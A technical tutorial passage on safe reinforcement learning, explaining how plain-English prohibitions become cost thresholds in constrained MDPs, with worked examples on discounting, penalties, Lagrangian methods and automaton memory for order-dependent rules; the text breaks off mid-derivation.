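# Natural-language safety rules as cost thresholds in sequential decision-making

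## Policies, costs and thresholds

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards for some outcomes, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. In safe reinforcement learning, a designer also prohibits certain things but leaves the agent free to find its own way of earning reward. Since 2020, several groups have tried to let people state these prohibitions in plain English. They usually assign a cost to each violation and limit the total cost the agent may accumulate on average.

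*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must not knock over the television, even if it stands on the best route through the house. This rule excludes some cleaning plans but doesn't choose among the rest, unlike an instruction such as "vacuum the hall, then the kitchen".

Their test bed, HazardWorld, includes a grid version of the same problem that is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is the whole situation, here a map of 13 by 13 squares holding the agent, a ball, a box, a key, and patches of lava, water and grass. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent can see, here the 7 by 7 block around it, so lava eight squares away is in the state but not the observation. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *reward* is 1 for the ball, 2 for the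 box and 3 for the key. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given what it observes or remembers. Part of a policy might be "with the key two squares to the left, go left nine times in ten, otherwise up." A *trajectory* is the record of a single run, such as "start, left, lava, left, key."

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. A reward or cost at step t is multiplied by γ to the power t, counting the first step as t = 0. With γ = 0.9, a key worth 3 counts as 2.43 on the third step and about 1.59 on the seventh. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and favours agents that collect rewards sooner. It also shrinks later costs, so a violation counts as 0.9 on the second step and about 0.14 on the twentieth.

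### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and cost in separate accounts. The agent seeks the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le h .$$

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and R is the reward. The cost function C assigns a penalty to each step, for instance 1 for stepping on lava and 0 otherwise. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows π. J_C is therefore the expected discounted cost, and h is the cost threshold, the highest J_C that a policy may have. (Other papers write it H, d or B, and call it a limit or a budget.) A policy with J_C above h is inadmissible, however much reward it collects.

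Suppose the agent can reach only the key, which lies behind a strip of lava. The straight route crosses one lava square on the second step and reaches the key on the third, for a discounted reward of 2.43 and a discounted cost of 0.9. The route around the lava takes four more steps, for a discounted reward of 1.59 and no cost. A policy that takes the lava route with probability p then has an expected reward of 1.59 + 0.84p and an expected cost of 0.9p. If h is 0.9 or more, the threshold allows any value of p. If h is 0, the agent must always go around. If h is 0.18, the best policy within the threshold takes the lava route with probability 0.2.

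Thresholds routinely produce answers like that last one, in which the best policy randomises. Without a threshold, some deterministic policy (one that never randomises) is always among the best, but a threshold can make every deterministic policy worse than the best randomised one. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which insisting on a deterministic policy can lose as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. An engineer might still insist on one, because random choices are hard to account for afterwards. This also makes the problem harder to compute. In general, even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the thresholds is at least as hard as finding a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once.

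The same post credits Eitan Altman's book on CMDPs with showing that an optimal policy can depend on the current state alone. This result assumes that C depends only on the current state and action, an assumption that rules about order can break.

### Why a fixed penalty does something else

The threshold selects a policy that no fixed penalty can single out, although a penalty would be simpler. With a penalty λ chosen in advance, the agent would receive R − λC at every step and maximise the total. At the lava strip, crossing gains 0.84 in reward and loses 0.9λ. If λ is below about 0.93, the agent always crosses, at five times the permitted cost of 0.18, and if λ is above it, the agent never crosses. At that value, every crossing probability p does equally well, so crossing one time in five scores no better than crossing every time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general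 point that even the ideal penalty leaves the right policy tied with others, some of which may break the constraint.

A penalty also sets an exchange rate between lava and keys, which someone who forbids lava has not specified. With λ = 1, the agent in the example stays off the lava only because the key is worth 3. If the key were worth 30, crossing would gain 8.4 against a penalty of 0.9, so the agent would cross. A threshold of zero would keep the agent off the lava in both cases.

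Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In their example, a neural network had to lose at least half of its parameters. A methodical search for a workable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needs one. A designer who lowers a penalty also relaxes the requirement, as raising the threshold would, but the change looks like routine tuning. The three researchers accept that a weighted sum may work better when the quantity is a soft preference.

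Experiments confirm that adjusting the penalty is a poor way to control an agent's behaviour. On simulated robots, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that tasks with high rewards needed larger penalties before the agent met its constraint, while the same penalties on low-reward tasks often gave badly suboptimal behaviour. In the lava grid of *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), when penalties were subtracted directly from the reward, even the smallest one tried, 0.01 on a scale that ran to 1, brought lava visits close to their minimum. Yang and colleagues also warn that large penalties can destabilise training and leave the agent motionless, a state in which it breaks few rules.

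### Training a policy under a threshold

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that linear programming finds the best admissible policy for a small map whose workings the designer knows completely. Larger problems call for a neural network as the policy. Training repeatedly runs the policy, estimates its reward and cost from the trajectories, and adjusts the network's parameters. Two families of methods add the threshold to this loop.

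One of them keeps the penalty λ but stops treating it as a constant. Under the name of *Lagrange multiplier*, λ becomes a price that responds to the policy's behaviour. After each round of training,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - h)\big),$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the cost is above h and falls while it is below.

In the lava strip example with h = 0.18, η = 0.5 and a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0, the agent at first crosses every time. J_C is therefore 0.9, and the multiplier rises by 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. Crossing is still worthwhile at 0.36, so the multiplier rises to 0.72 and then to 1.08. The penalty for crossing is now 0.97, which exceeds the gain of 0.84, so training pushes the policy towards the long way round. If crossings drop to one in ten, J_C is 0.09, below the threshold, and the multiplier falls to 1.035.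 It must fall further to reach about 0.93, where the agent is indifferent between the two routes and can settle on one crossing in five.

Whether the process settles depends on whether the policy or the penalty multiplier adapts faster. If the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier, it never finds the mixture of going round and crossing. It always goes round while the multiplier falls from 1.26 to 1.17, 1.08 and 0.99, then always crosses when the multiplier reaches 0.90, which sends the multiplier back to 1.26. The average cost over those five rounds is exactly 0.18, although the policy in one of them costs 0.9. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* finds the same oscillation in a simulation with one state and two actions, and concludes that the policy should adapt more slowly than the multiplier. By its account, nearly all the papers that update the two at different speeds make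 the policy faster. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* does this too, yet reports stable convergence on grid and robot tasks, perhaps because the best policies there had little need to randomise. Other work damps the changes in the multiplier. On a small problem that no fixed penalty could solve, Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer at every constraint level they tried, provided that the controller setting the multiplier was sufficiently damped. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps adjusting the multiplier while the agent is at work, running the policy for the current multiplier for a fixed number of steps before each change.

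A threshold of zero disrupts this mechanism because the Lagrange multiplier can never decrease. Costs for violations are never negative, so J_C − h cannot be negative either. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack, which is impossible under an absolute ban because no policy can have a cost below zero.

The other family of methods corrects the policy directly, without subtracting a cost penalty from the reward. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split each update in two. The algorithm first improves the reward, ignoring the cost but staying close to the current policy so that estimates from recent trajectories remain roughly valid. If the new policy's cost exceeds the threshold, the algorithm then *projects* the policy, replacing it with the nearest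 one that complies. At the lava strip, a reward step might raise the probability of crossing from 0.18 to 0.30, for a cost of 0.27. If the threshold is 0.18, the projection then lowers the probability to 0.20. If the reward step had raised the probability only to 0.19, the projection would have changed nothing. In a real network, the algorithm can only approximate the boundary, using how the cost changes near the current parameters.

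The earlier method of Achiam and colleagues handles reward and threshold in a single calculation, which may have no solution if the current policy already violates the threshold. The projection method can still move such a policy back towards compliance. Its drawback, as *CSPO* (2026) observes, is that it applies the threshold only after the reward step. On four simulated control tasks, the projection method averaged about 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier algorithms and around 15 per cent more reward.

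Neither method promises that the cost stays below h at every update. For a policy that complies before the update, both papers prove a bound of the same form on the cost afterwards:

$$J_C \le h + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here δ is the size of the neighbourhood, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, from any state, that would result from following the new policy for one step. With δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is about 13ε when γ = 0.9 and about 1,400ε when γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, but for an agent that looks far ahead, the guarantee is weak unless the steps are tiny.

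### From formulas to sentences

For two decades after Altman published his book in 1999, people who used CMDPs wrote C and h by hand. That takes expertise which the owner of a household robot is unlikely to have. In *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*, Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020) observed that people find it fairly easy to say what an agent should not do, but hard to design a reward function that produces the same behaviour. They trained agents on constraints written in structured language and showed that the agents could transfer what they had learned to other tasks. Their system relied on a constraint checker, a model that learned from labelled examples to predict whether behaviour had violated the text. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) points out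 that the checker therefore needed ground-truth costs, which are unavailable for many tasks.

Yang and colleagues objected instead that the checker's verdicts ended up as negative rewards, which brought back the exchange rate between lava and keys. They made the sentence x part of the CMDP, so that the cost becomes C(s, a, x) and the threshold becomes h_C(x). They trained a system to estimate both from the text and used the projection method for the policy. They also sorted instructions into three kinds, which later work has kept.

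A *budgetary* instruction limits how often the agent may do something. For example, one instruction gives the agent special shoes that are good for up to five steps on lava. "Do not enter the blue square" is also classed as budgetary, with a budget of zero. A *relational* instruction sets a distance, as in "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them," so dry squares within two steps of water also have a cost. A *sequential* instruction forbids a place only after some earlier event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." The same water square has a cost of 0 for an agent that has stayed off the grass and 1 for an agent that hasn't, even though the map looks identical in both cases.

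## Writing a prohibition as a cost

"Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" is the sentence with which Yang and colleagues make their case for plain English. They print it next to the formula that it would replace. With N for the last step of the run, the formula is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,s_t\in\text{lava}\,]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,\text{no } t'<t \text{ has } s_{t'}\in\text{water}\,]=0 .$$

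An *indicator*, written **1**[...], is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first indicator is 1 when the agent is on lava at step t. The second is 1 when the agent has not been on water at any earlier step. Their product is 1 only when both are true. The formula means that the number of steps on lava with no earlier visit to water is zero.

In the run "start, water, lava", the agent is on lava at t = 2, so the first indicator is 1. The second is 0, because the agent was on water at t = 1. Every product in this run is 0, and the agent has obeyed. The run "start, lava, lava, water, lava" comes out differently:

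| Step t | Place | On lava? | No earlier water? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | lava | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | lava | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | water | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | lava | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 2, so the agent has broken the rule. The lava at t = 4 adds nothing because the visit to water has lifted the ban.

The last column is the cost function C for this rule. For the rule against walking on water after grass, only the indicators change. The first becomes "on water" and the second becomes "some earlier step was on grass". Under that rule, the earlier event imposes a ban instead of lifting one.

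The formula also assigns a cost to an agent that steps on lava and never goes near the water. The English is arguably unclear about this case, because someone who reads "before" as comparing two visits might think the agent broke no rule, since it made only one.

The formula requires a plain count of violations to be exactly zero in a single run. Yang and colleagues train their agent on a looser problem, in which the expected discounted cost must stay below a threshold, and they leave enforcing zero violations to future work in a footnote. How far the two requirements differ depends partly on the averaging over runs and partly on how the designer sets and discounts the cost of each violation.

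### What to charge for

The formula adds 1 for every step the agent spends on forbidden lava, so standing still there for three steps adds 3. However, the running count that Yang and colleagues give their agent goes up only when the agent moves forward onto a hazard, so turning on the spot adds nothing.

A designer can instead assign a cost to the first violation only. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) do this with two flags in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*. The first flag starts at 1, drops to 0 when the system first leaves its permitted region, and stays there. The second is 1 at the step when the first drops and 0 at all other steps. If the cost at each step equals the second flag, a run's total cost is at most 1, and the run in the table costs 1 instead of 2.

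Without discounting, the first-violation cost averaged over many runs is the violation probability, the chance that a run breaks the rule at least once. The average every-violation cost is the expected number of violations. These two averages can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy breaks the rule in 1 run out of 100, spending 20 steps on the lava, and another breaks it in 10 runs out of 100, spending one step there each time. The first policy has a violation probability of 0.01 and an expected 0.2 violations per run, while both values are 0.1 for the second. A limit of 0.15 on the expected number of violations therefore admits only the second policy, while a limit of 0.05 on the violation probability admits only the first.

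The expected number of violations is at least the probability of a violation, since every run with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to show that a limit on the undiscounted count also limits the probability, though it may exclude policies that the probability limit would allow. The count is the better measure if each step on lava burns the robot a little more, while the probability is better if the first step destroys it.

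Rules that contain a number raise the same question. For the shoes that survive five steps on lava, Yang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step and set the threshold to 5. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) treats a limit of three touches as a rule about the whole run, which the agent breaks at the fourth touch. The cost stays at 0 until then, so the threshold limits the probability of exceeding three touches rather than the number of touches.

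If the run ends as soon as the agent breaks the rule, counting only the first violation is the same as counting every violation. Dong and colleagues end the run there, so they can read the average cost per run as the probability of a violation. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, make a similar assumption. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays in the unsafe set and receives no further reward, which reasonably describes a two-legged robot that has fallen over.

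However, ending the run also makes the agent lose any reward it could still have collected, which acts as a penalty on top of the threshold. In the training version of HazardWorld's grid, an agent that steps on forbidden lava at the start forfeits a ball, a box and a key, worth 6 before discounting, while an agent that has already picked up all three forfeits nothing. Ending the run therefore brings back the trade-off between lava and keys that the threshold was meant to remove, at a rate that changes during the run.

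The designer must also decide whether to assign a cost to an act that makes a later act forbidden. In an example from Dong and colleagues, "Don't touch lava after you touch grass", touching the lava incurs the whole cost and touching the grass incurs none. They point out that such sparse costs make it hard for an agent to learn which early actions led to the violation, and they train a model to assign some of the cost to earlier steps.

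A cruder scheme also assigns a cost to the steps that lead up to a violation. Suppose the designer assigns a cost of 0.5 to the first touch of grass and another 0.5 to the first touch of lava after it. An agent that crosses the grass and then avoids the lava obeys the rule but still incurs a cost of 0.5. The average cost is now half the probability of touching grass plus half the probability of breaking the rule, so a threshold of 0 would ban touching grass altogether, even though the rule allows it.

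To collect sequential rules, Yang and colleagues gave crowdworkers a "trigger block" and a "dangerous block" and asked them to warn a friend. One worker, evidently given water as both blocks, wrote "Do not touch the water or water will become risky." If the cost follows the prompt, only steps on water after the first incur a cost, although the worker's words prohibit the first step too.

### A threshold of zero

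Because charges of this kind are never negative, a policy that meets a threshold of 0 has zero probability of ever violating the rule. If a policy has probability p of incurring a charge of 1 at step t, this adds γ^t × p to the expected discounted cost, and no other step can subtract from it. A total of 0 therefore requires p to be 0 at every step. The probability of a violation at any time is at most the sum of these probabilities, so it is also 0. This holds for any discount factor above 0, whether the designer charges for every violation or only the first.

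The printed formula and the constrained problem agree only when the threshold is 0. Wachi and colleagues list two separate formulations for limiting the discounted cost. One limits its average over runs, and the other limits it in every run with probability 1. With a threshold of 0, both permit exactly the same policies. With a positive threshold, the first also permits policies that exceed the threshold in some runs, as long as the average stays within it.

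The argument fails if some steps have negative costs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require an expected total cost of at most 0 but tolerate a small probability of violation. They divide that probability evenly among the steps of the run and subtract each step's share from its cost. If the tolerated probability is 5 per cent over 200 steps, a safe step costs −0.00025 and an unsafe one 0.99975. Without discounting, the subtracted shares add up to 0.05 over a full run, so an expected total of zero is compatible with one violation in twenty runs. A reader who sees "≤ 0" in a paper therefore has to check whether any costs are negative before concluding that the policy never breaks the rule.

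### Late violations weigh less

Above zero, the meaning of a threshold depends on when violations happen. Suppose the cost is 1 at the first violation and 0 otherwise, and let T be the step of that violation. The discounted cost of a run is then γ^T, or 0 if the agent never breaks the rule. Averaging over runs gives

$$J_C=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}\,P(T=n).$$

With γ = 0.99, a violation has a weight of 0.904 at step 10, 0.134 at step 200 and 0.0066 at step 500. A policy that is certain to break the rule at step 500 therefore has a lower expected cost (0.0066) than a policy with a 1% chance of breaking it at step 10 (0.0090).

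These weights make sense if the run is imagined to have a 1 per cent chance of ending after every step for some outside reason. The run reaches step n with probability 0.99^n, so the expected discounted cost is exactly the probability that the agent breaks the rule before the run ends. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, describe discounting this way, as a deadline drawn at random. Wagener and colleagues build it into their definition of safety, which is a weighted average of the chances of staying safe over runs of every possible length. If a robot's job really can stop at any moment, the threshold is the violation probability that its owner tolerates. But with γ = 0.99 the imagined runs last 100 steps on average, and only 13 per cent of them reach step 200.

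An owner who sets h = 0.05 is more likely to care about a definite period, such as the first n steps. A bound for that period follows in two lines. If the first violation comes at step n or earlier, its weight γ^T is at least γ^n. Runs of this sort therefore contribute at least γ^n × P(T ≤ n) to the expected cost, which is itself at most h:

$$\gamma^{n}P(T\le n)\;\le\;J_C\;\le\;h\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad P(T\le n)\;\le\;\frac{h}{\gamma^{n}} .$$

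The bound also holds if every violation adds a cost, because the extra costs can only raise J_C. For h = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, it limits the probability of a violation to 5.5 per cent by step 10, 13.7 per cent by step 100 and 37.3 per cent by step 200. The limit reaches 99.9 per cent at step 298 and exceeds 100 per cent from step 299 onwards, where it no longer restricts the probability.

No better bound is possible from h and γ alone. If the forbidden lava lies at the end of a corridor that takes 299 steps to walk, a policy that always crosses it has an expected cost of 0.0495, which is within the threshold. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.9 and h = 0.18, the agent could cross the lava strip one time in five when it lay at t = 1, but could always cross it if it lay at t = 17.

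It might seem that only an odd layout could cause trouble, but a steady small risk is enough. Consider a robot with a 1 in 2,000 chance of slipping onto the lava at each step. Its expected discounted first-violation cost is

$$\frac{0.0005}{1-0.99\times 0.9995}\approx 0.048,$$

so it satisfies a threshold of 0.05. Yet it breaks the rule within 500 steps in 22 per cent of runs, within 2,000 steps in 63 per cent, and sooner or later in all of them. Applying the threshold to every run separately would not repair the corridor example either. A first violation at step 299 costs less than 0.05 in the run where it happens, so even this stricter limit allows it every time.

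### Changing the discount or the horizon

One response is to keep the discount and lower the threshold. Paternain and colleagues prove that a policy stays safe up to step n with a chosen probability if the designer sets the threshold to the tolerated violation probability multiplied by γ^n. To limit the probability of a violation by step 500 to 5 per cent with γ = 0.99, the designer has to set the threshold h to about 0.00033. The guarantee doesn't cover later steps. The threshold is also very strict at the beginning, since it allows a violation at step 0 in only about one run in 3,000.

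Such a small threshold is hard to check by running the policy. Yang and colleagues updated their policy after batches of 10,000 steps, or 50 full-length runs. A single violation near the start of one run would put the batch's estimated cost near 0.02, about sixty times the threshold, while a batch without violations would give an estimate of 0. Neither estimate is much help in determining whether the true cost is above or below 0.00033.

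The most direct remedy is to leave the cost undiscounted. With the first-violation flag of Cordiano and colleagues, the expected sum over an endless run is then exactly the violation probability, and h is a limit on that probability, as most people would assume. However, reward and cost no longer shrink together. At step 300, a key counts for about a twentieth of its original value if γ = 0.99, while a violation still counts in full. The best policy may therefore change over time, even when the map and the agent's position are the same. To let the policy account for this, Cordiano and colleagues add to the state a variable that starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ at every step.

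Some problems also have no solution without the discount. The expected sum stays small only if the chance of a first violation falls quickly as the run goes on. The robot with the 1 in 2,000 slip can't satisfy any threshold below 1, because over an endless run it is certain to slip eventually. Cordiano and colleagues show that a system can satisfy the constraint if, for example, its random disturbances die down as it settles. In many household tasks, nothing guarantees that this will happen. The discount makes the risk of an eventual violation look small in these tasks, but doesn't remove it.

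One compromise is to give the cost its own discount factor, as Wachi and colleagues do in their constrained problem. If that factor is 0.999, a threshold of 0.05 bounds the violation probability up to step 2,994 instead of step 298, which postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. A Lagrangian method can merge reward and cost into one signal and learn a single estimate of its future total when the two factors are equal, but otherwise it has to estimate the two totals separately. The guarantee against overshooting the threshold during training also weakens. For the same step size and the same ε, the worst-case overshoot rises from about 1,400ε at a factor of 0.99 to about 141,000ε at 0.999.

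The alternative is to fix the length of the run and add up the costs without a discount. The formula for lava and water already does this, as do Yang and colleagues in their experiments. Their problem statement has a single discount factor, γ, but their experimental settings use 0.99 for the reward and 1.0 for the cost, with a limit of 200 steps. Dong and colleagues also define the cost of a run without a discount.

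A fixed run length makes the sum easy to interpret, but the limit applies to each run separately. A robot with a 5 per cent chance of a violation per run, working one run a day, has a 79 per cent chance of at least one violation in 30 days. The best policy also depends on how much time is left. An agent with 100 steps left can visit the water first and then cross the lava to the key, but with five steps left it may be unable to reach the key without breaking the rule.

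Designers can also combine a fixed length with a discounted cost. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) gives a lemma by which a discounted limit keeps the violation probability below a chosen level, provided that γ is high enough and the run short enough. Mestres and colleagues work out how much the guarantee loosens otherwise. For a run with steps 0 to N, discounting multiplies the guaranteed violation probability by

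$$\kappa=\frac{1-\gamma^{N+1}}{(N+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^{N}} .$$

With γ = 0.99 and 200 steps, κ is about 3.2, so a target of 5 per cent becomes a guarantee of 16 per cent. With 500 steps, κ is about 30 and the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. Dividing each step's allowance by κ restores the original target but makes the constraint stricter. Even so, Mestres and colleagues found a discount factor below 1 worked better in practice when they trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, combining it with a cost that rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region.

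## Why rules about order need memory

Suppose an agent reaches the same square at the edge of a pool in two runs on the same HazardWorld map, once along a bare path and once across a patch of grass. The map hasn't changed, so both runs are now in the same state s, and in both the agent can take the same action a, a step into the water. The rule against walking on water after grass permits that step in the first run and forbids it in the second. A cost function that depends only on the state and the action can't express this rule, because it gives a single value for C(s, a), while the rule requires 0 in the first run and 1 in the second.

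A compromise value such as 0.5 doesn't help. Suppose half of all runs pass over the grass, for reasons outside the agent's control. A careful policy steps into the water only in the runs without grass, and a perverse one only in the runs with grass. Both touch the grass in half their runs and enter the water in half, from the same square and at the same step. Expected cost adds up the steps separately, so any cost based on state and action has the same expected total under both policies, even if it also penalizes touching the grass. No threshold can therefore admit the careful policy, which never breaks the rule, and exclude the perverse one, which breaks it in half its runs.

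Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, studied the same problem with rewards. They wanted to reward a robot for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it, but the state in which coffee has just arrived looks the same whether or not anyone asked. A reward or cost is *Markovian* if it depends only on the present state and action, and this one does not. Standard methods for finding the best policy assume Markovian rewards, because they calculate one value for each state regardless of what led to it. Designers could already add variables to the state to record the relevant past, but Bacchus and colleagues observed that choosing a small set of variables took considerable cleverness, and they built an algorithm to do it.

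### From history to memory state

Applying the grass rule requires knowing only whether the agent has walked on grass. A *memory state* is a summary of the past that is sufficient to apply a rule. A *finite automaton* consists of a fixed, finite set of memory states and a table for moving between them after each step.

For this rule, the automaton has three memory states. It starts in *clear* and stays there while the agent walks on bare floor, lava or water. The first step on grass moves it to *grassed*, and the next step on water moves it to *broken*, which it never leaves. In the run "water, floor, grass, floor, water", the states after each step are clear, clear, grassed, grassed and broken. In the run "floor, water, grass", the agent steps on water before grass, which the rule permits, and the automaton ends in grassed.

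Pairing the environment's state s with the memory state q gives the *augmented state* (s, q). The cost function becomes

$$C\big((s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q=\text{grassed and } a \text{ leads onto water}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two agents at the edge of the pool are now in different augmented states, (s, clear) and (s, grassed), so their costs can differ. The cost again depends only on the present. This version assigns a cost to the first violation only. To assign a cost to every violation, the designer removes *broken* and keeps the automaton in *grassed* when the agent enters the water.

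Bacchus and colleagues showed when such an expansion is faithful to the original problem. Each possible run of the original must match exactly one run of the expanded problem that starts in a state labelled with an empty history, with the same probabilities and rewards. If this holds, a best policy for the expanded problem is also best for the original. The agent can follow it by updating the label after each step it observes.

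Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, applied the construction to costs and thresholds. They split the cost function into three parts. The first translates each step into a symbol such as "grass", "water" or "other". The second is an automaton that uses the symbol to update its memory state, and the third is a table that assigns a cost to each memory state. The automaton can stay small even when the environment's state is a screenful of pixels, if the translation into symbols is right.

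One rule prohibits "dithering", which means moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. If the agent has just moved left, right, left, then moving right breaks the rule, although the same move from a standstill would not. For this rule, the memory state records how much of the pattern the agent has just completed.

### Counters and combined rules

The rule "at most five steps on lava" needs a counter rather than a flag. Two more steps on lava keep an agent that has already taken three within the limit but put an agent that has taken four over it, so the memory must distinguish three from four. The same argument applies to every pair of counts from 0 to 5, so the rule needs six memory states while it is intact and a seventh for when the agent has broken it. Yang and colleagues' threshold of 5 avoids the counter because it limits only the average number of steps over many runs.

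When several rules apply at once, the memory must record progress on all of them, so their numbers of memory states multiply. The lava counter has seven memory states and the grass automaton has three, which makes up to 21 combinations. Ten rules about order with ten different triggers need ten flags, which have 1,024 combinations. On a map with 169 squares, the agent's position and the flags alone give 173,056 augmented states. Rules with the same trigger need fewer flags. For example, "no water after grass" and "no lava after grass" can share one.

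A neural network can take ten flags as ten extra inputs, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each of their 1,024 combinations. But it still has to learn how to behave in combinations that rarely come up in training.

A small change in wording can also greatly change how much memory a rule needs. "No water within ten steps of being on grass" requires a countdown from 10 to 0, which has 11 values. "No water exactly ten steps after being on grass" requires a record of which of the last ten steps were on grass, which has 1,024 possible values. Bacchus and colleagues use a formula of this second kind to show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. When it is avoidable, their algorithm may at first create more labels than necessary, but standard methods for shrinking automata can then merge the labels that make no difference to future rewards.

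Some rules, such as "never take more steps on water than you have taken on grass", cannot be checked with any finite memory. Suppose one agent has taken m steps on grass and another has taken n, with n larger than m, and neither has yet been on water. If each now takes n steps on water, only the first breaks the rule. The memory must therefore distinguish every possible number of grass steps, and there is no largest one. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) uses the standard term *regular* for a set of sequences that some finite automaton recognises. The sequences that break this rule do not form a regular set.

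Quint and colleagues note that their framework could also use richer machines, such as pushdown automata, which add a stack of unlimited height. For the rule about water and grass, the machine would add a token to the stack for each step on grass and remove one for each step on water. The agent breaks the rule if it steps on water when the stack is empty.

In practice, limiting the length of the run makes the memory finite again. In a 200-step run, the agent can be at most 200 grass steps ahead, so a counter with 201 values and a marker for a broken rule are enough. But even a finite memory can have far too many possible states to list. The rule "Never return to a square you have visited" requires a record of which of the 169 squares the agent has entered, and there are about 7 × 10⁵⁰ possible records.

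### Why the policy needs the memory too

A designer could calculate the cost from the flag but leave the flag out of the policy's input. The cost of each violation would then be correct, but the agent would lack the information to predict which actions would break the rule.

Suppose crossing the water earns a reward of 1, the detour earns 0.6, and the agent has touched grass in half of all runs before it must choose. Without memory, the agent must cross with the same probability p whether or not it has touched grass. Half of the crossings are violations, so the violation probability is p/2 and the expected reward is 0.6 + 0.4p. If the designer permits no violations, p must be 0 and the expected reward is 0.6. If the permitted violation probability is 0.1, p can be 0.2 and the expected reward is 0.68.

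With memory, the agent can cross without risk in every run that has no grass. If it takes the detour in every run with grass, its average reward is 0.8, the mean of 1 and 0.6. If the permitted probability of a violation is 0.1, it can also cross in one in five of the runs with grass, which raises the average to 0.84.

| Permitted violation probability | Best reward without memory | Best reward with memory |
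|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent without memory has to break the rule in a quarter of its runs to earn what the agent with memory earns without breaking it. It also gains 0.08 from each 0.1 increase in the threshold, compared with 0.04 for the agent with memory, because half of its additional crossings are harmless. A designer who withholds the memory flag therefore has a stronger reason to tolerate violations.

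Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, ran this comparison on simulated robots. Their rules concerned recent behaviour, such as a limit on a robot's average speed over the last 50 steps, and they aimed for 90 per cent of runs to comply throughout. Both versions of their agent learned from safety scores that took the history into account, but only one gave the policy a learned summary of that history. The version with the summary did better with a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a car rewarded for driving in circles.

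Quint and colleagues also added the automaton's memory state to the policy's inputs. In six of twelve robot tasks, the agent then earned at least as much reward and accumulated less cost over training. The count falls to four if the comparison uses violations at the end of training. These results are weak evidence about memory because the rule in those tasks, to avoid touching hazards, doesn't depend on history. The automaton tracked how close the nearest hazard was, so the benefit probably came from giving the network a convenient summary of its own sensor readings.

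An automaton can also block actions directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) uses one in a supervisor that disables any action that would complete a forbidden sequence. When Quint and colleagues tried blocking in Atari games, violations fell to zero while the block was on. In Space Invaders, where one rule forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row, they also switched the block off after training. The agent then broke that rule 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for an agent trained without the rule. It had apparently learned to rely on the block. Blocking also requires a permitted action at every step, and an agent that has crossed grass has none if it reaches a square with water on every side.

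### What the policy can forget

Once the flag is part of the state, the agent can forget the rest of its history. This follows from Altman's result that randomised policies based on the current state are enough for thresholds on expected discounted cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* sets out the proof, which applies to augmented states as it does to ordinary ones. Write x for the augmented state (s, q), and define the *occupancy* of a policy π as

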